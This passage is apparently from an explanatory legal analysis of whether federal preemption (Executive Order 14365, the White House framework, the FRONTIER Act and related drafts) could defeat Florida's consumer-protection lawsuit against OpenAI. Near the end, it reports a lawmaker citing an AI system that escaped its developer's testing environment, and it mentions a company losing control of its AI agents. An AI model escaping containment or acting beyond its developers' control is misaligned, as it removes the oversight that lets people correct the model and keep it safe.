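OpenAI could also avoid much of the case if Congress overrode the state laws Florida is suing under. Since 2025, the White House and some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to limit state regulation of AI. As of early December 2026, none of these attempts has become law, so no federal statute written for AI restricts what Florida can ask a court to do.

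### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Republicans were circulating similar language again by November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but Congress didn't adopt it.

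President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order gave federal officials four main tasks:

- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and the states on the list would lose some federal broadband money.
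- The FTC and the Federal Communications Commission were to work on federal policies that could override state laws.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a bill for Congress.

The order says that the draft bill must not propose overriding lawful state protections for children. That exception doesn't cover the other three tasks, so the task force can still challenge a state law on child safety.

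The order has had little visible effect in court. The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department still hadn't published it when Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that spring. Colorado's law, the only one the order criticizes by name, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on April 9, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled.

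On July 1, the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law could override laws like Colorado's. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have led the effort in Congress. They released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4 and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The House sent the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. It will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says this could lead to a federal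 standard but won't end the differences among state laws. Trump could veto a bill that leaves the states more power than he wants.

### Why an executive order can't displace state law

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president generally can't make that law alone. Congress has to pass it or authorize an agency to issue binding rules. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with the state, six to three, because neither a treaty nor a statute gave Bush's directive the force of domestic law.

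Trump's order likewise doesn't bind a judge in Highlands County. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the order can affect a state law only after the Commerce Department refers the law to the task force, the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction. FDUTPA would be an odd law to refer, because Florida passed it in 1973 and it applies to nearly every business. The order doesn't define "State AI law," but that phrase doesn't naturally describe a general ban on deceiving customers.

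The FTC's statement wouldn't help OpenAI much either. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law and doesn't bind the courts. The president's order directed the FTC to address state laws that require a model to alter truthful answers, but Florida accuses OpenAI of making false claims and giving dangerous advice. FDUTPA also requires courts to follow the FTC's interpretations as they stood in 2017, so a new one would carry less weight.

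The Justice Department could still send lawyers to Highlands County to argue that Florida's requests harm national interests. Federal law lets it do that in state courts, but there is no report that it has done so.

### The claims against the wording of each proposal

Even a new federal statute might leave most of Florida's case intact, because all the leading proposals protect generally applicable laws, meaning those that don't single out AI. Congress can override those laws too, but it would have to explain why a ban on false advertising should apply to a carmaker but not to OpenAI. The proposals don't protect laws written specifically for AI, which courts can easily identify as the kind Congress meant to override.

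The table shows how each proposal would probably affect Florida's ten counts and the order it requested in September, which would bar the development of new models without independent guardrails.

| Proposal | Florida's ten counts | Halt to new models |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Mostly survive | Probably barred |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Mostly survive, except for penalties over users' crimes | Probably barred |
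| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Survive | Probably survives |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Survive | Uncertain |
| FRONTIER Act with Trahan's November proposal | Survive | More likely to survive |

The moratorium exempted general laws only if they treated AI the same as comparable technology. A ban on false advertising could meet that condition, but a halt aimed at new AI models probably couldn't.

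The White House framework, a four-page set of recommendations released on March 20, is the greatest threat to Florida's case among these proposals. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* quotes it as preserving "particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers," a description that fits FDUTPA very well. But the framework would also bar states from penalizing developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." That could protect OpenAI from penalties over the shooting at Florida State University, a crime committed by a user. It would apply less easily to the suicides, since suicide isn't a crime.

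The third-party clause could also fill a gap in Section 230, which protects a company only when someone else supplied the information. Under the framework, protection would depend on who committed the unlawful act rather than who wrote the words, a difference Proskauer (2026) also points out, so it wouldn't matter that ChatGPT had composed its own answers to Phoenix Ikner. Florida's best reply would be that it wants to penalize OpenAI for its design rather than for Ikner's crime. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, the framework gives some support for that distinction because it recommends that Congress itself require safety features for minors.

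A halt to new models would conflict with another part of the framework, which says states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "inherently interstate" and affects national security. OpenAI could argue that using a general statute to stop its research amounts to regulating AI development.

The June draft uses narrower wording. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model," according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. FDUTPA doesn't specifically regulate AI, so even the requested halt might survive, though it concerns development. The draft would also exempt common-law remedies, which cover most of Florida's other claims, and rules on offering a model to the public, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise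 Compliance*. OpenAI would have to persuade a judge to put the draft's evident purpose ahead of its wording.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill preserves general laws, laws protecting minors, and rules on how companies deploy AI. None of Florida's ten counts falls clearly within the three areas. The deaths in the complaint also fall far short of the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

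An order requiring independent guardrails before OpenAI trains a new model is harder to classify. If an outside body had to approve the safeguards, the order would closely resemble a new outside verification requirement. Florida would answer that the court had issued it under a general law, but the summary doesn't explain which rule takes precedence when a general law creates an obligation in one of the prohibited areas.

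The bill creates a second problem for the halt Florida wants. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Florida's injunction could last until the end of a trial. The bill makes this procedure the only one available to federal officials and doesn't mention state courts, but OpenAI could argue that an open-ended state order would undermine the bill's time limits.

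The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). A driver injured in a car without an airbag sued under state law. The federal safety statute expressly preserved some state claims, but the justices rejected hers five to four because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety equipment. So a clause that preserves general laws wouldn't guarantee that every order under those laws survives.

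Trahan's November proposal would make the argument harder for OpenAI. She called for "floor preemption," under which a state law would stand if it protected people more than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported. Judges would then have to decide whether an order is more protective if it delays both a model's risks and its safety improvements.

### What Florida's legislature didn't pass

Governor DeSantis wanted Florida to write its own AI rules. In December 2025, he proposed legislation that would, among other things, let parents read their children's conversations with chatbots, set limits on use and receive alerts about worrying behavior. He argued, correctly, that an executive order couldn't stop a state legislature from acting.

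His plan failed in 2026 in a legislature his own party controlled. Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan reported in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (2026) that the Florida House had left AI regulation to the federal government for two years. The 2027 session could turn out differently, because the new speaker, Sam Garrison, urged members in November to treat the dangers of AI as urgent.

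Uthmeier, who was DeSantis's chief of staff before becoming attorney general, is seeking some of the same protections through the courts. His lawyers object that parents can't see what their children tell ChatGPT, and argue that the federal children's privacy law gives parents of children under 13 the right to see it. In September he went further than the governor's proposals for parents and asked a judge to remove minors from ChatGPT altogether.

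A lawsuit lets the attorney general act without waiting for the House, but a judgment would bind OpenAI and not Google or Anthropic. Legislators could hold hearings, choose an age limit and apply it to every company, while a judge has to work from the evidence about one. Critics can also fairly object that Uthmeier is asking a judge for rules the House declined to write. The state can reply that the legislature passed FDUTPA in 1973, in language broad enough to cover unfair practices nobody had thought of then.

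Uthmeier has also asked legislators for new powers. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) described his September plan to punish companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes. Congress could override such a law more easily than the lawsuit, because the law would be written for AI. The law would also directly contradict the White House's proposal to protect developers from penalties for other people's crimes.

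Republicans are divided over preemption. Trump endorsed Uthmeier's election campaign while trying to restrict the states, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a rival draft that would repeal Section 230, which OpenAI might use as a defense in Florida. Alston & Bird noted that the draft also differs from the White House's plan on developers' liability.

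Political pressure has sometimes worked where the executive order could not. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia's AI bill died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator. No one has reported a similar letter about Florida's lawsuit, and Uthmeier has just won a four-year term.

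### One state and a national product

In the executive order, the president also accuses states of regulating beyond their borders. Judges have long held that because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, it also limits state laws, even when Congress hasn't acted. OpenAI could argue that Florida would be setting rules for the whole country, since a model that Florida barred it from developing would be unavailable in every state.

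Florida's best answer is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court left in place California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs. California produces very little pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The justices still refused to treat a state law as almost automatically invalid because it affects business in other states. They were mainly concerned with whether a state favors its own companies over outsiders, and Florida has no chatbot maker to protect from OpenAI.

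The court was more divided over another test, which lets judges strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Five justices rejected the pork producers' claim, but for different reasons, and four would have let it continue. OpenAI could therefore still present evidence that the burden of an order would far outweigh its benefit to Floridians.

*Ross* helps Florida most with ChatGPT's advertising and its treatment of users in the state. OpenAI can change a notice or setting based on where a user lives, just as a farmer can sell different pork in different markets. It helps much less with halting new models. California set a condition for farmers who wanted to sell pork there, while Florida wants to restrict OpenAI's work in California even if the result is never sold in Florida.

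The Colorado case didn't test these principles, since the state replaced its law before any court ruled. Jenner & Block pointed out that the Justice Department's complaint didn't mention interstate effects. The department's equal-protection argument doesn't obviously apply to Florida's lawsuit, because Florida isn't asking OpenAI to change how ChatGPT treats people of different races or sexes.

### The argument for one national rule

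The White House, much of the AI industry and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a national standard, though they disagree about how strict it should be. They argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, particularly for small companies. The argument is strongest for training large models, because OpenAI can't easily train a separate model for each state, so a single strict judge could determine which model users in every state get. A federal agency could also hire specialists and see classified evidence about security threats, which a county judge usually can't.

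At least ten states are now suing OpenAI, and their judges could order conflicting safeguards. OpenAI has asked for industry-wide policies. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, supported federal oversight by citing an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). She was apparently referring to the July attack on Hugging Face that Florida uses to justify its own injunction.

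Defenders of state enforcement include EPIC, DeSantis and the attorneys general suing OpenAI. Their best argument is that Congress hasn't passed protections to replace the states' own. Just Security counted nearly 100 AI measures in 38 states, and objected that the White House framework would impose duties on developers only for child safety. Even those duties would be lighter than the ones in some states' laws, according to Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*. The June draft contained no protections for children, because Obernolte planned to leave them to separate legislation.

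Just Security also accuses AI companies of telling legislators that existing law is enough to govern AI, then telling judges that it doesn't apply to chatbots. OpenAI's defense in the Florida State suits, that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company had no duty to warn, fits the second part of that accusation. If a court accepts this defense, the case for new state legislation becomes stronger.

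The case for a single national rule is therefore much stronger against Florida's proposed halt than against its claims about advertising and children's data. States have for generations policed false advertising by companies that sell the same goods nationwide, and an order to stop making a false promise to Florida parents wouldn't prevent OpenAI from building anything.

A federal law could also let Florida take part in national enforcement. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in would receive reports on dangerous incidents and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This would give Uthmeier much stronger powers against a company that lost control of its AI agents, but he would still need state law to act on most of what ChatGPT says to teenagers.
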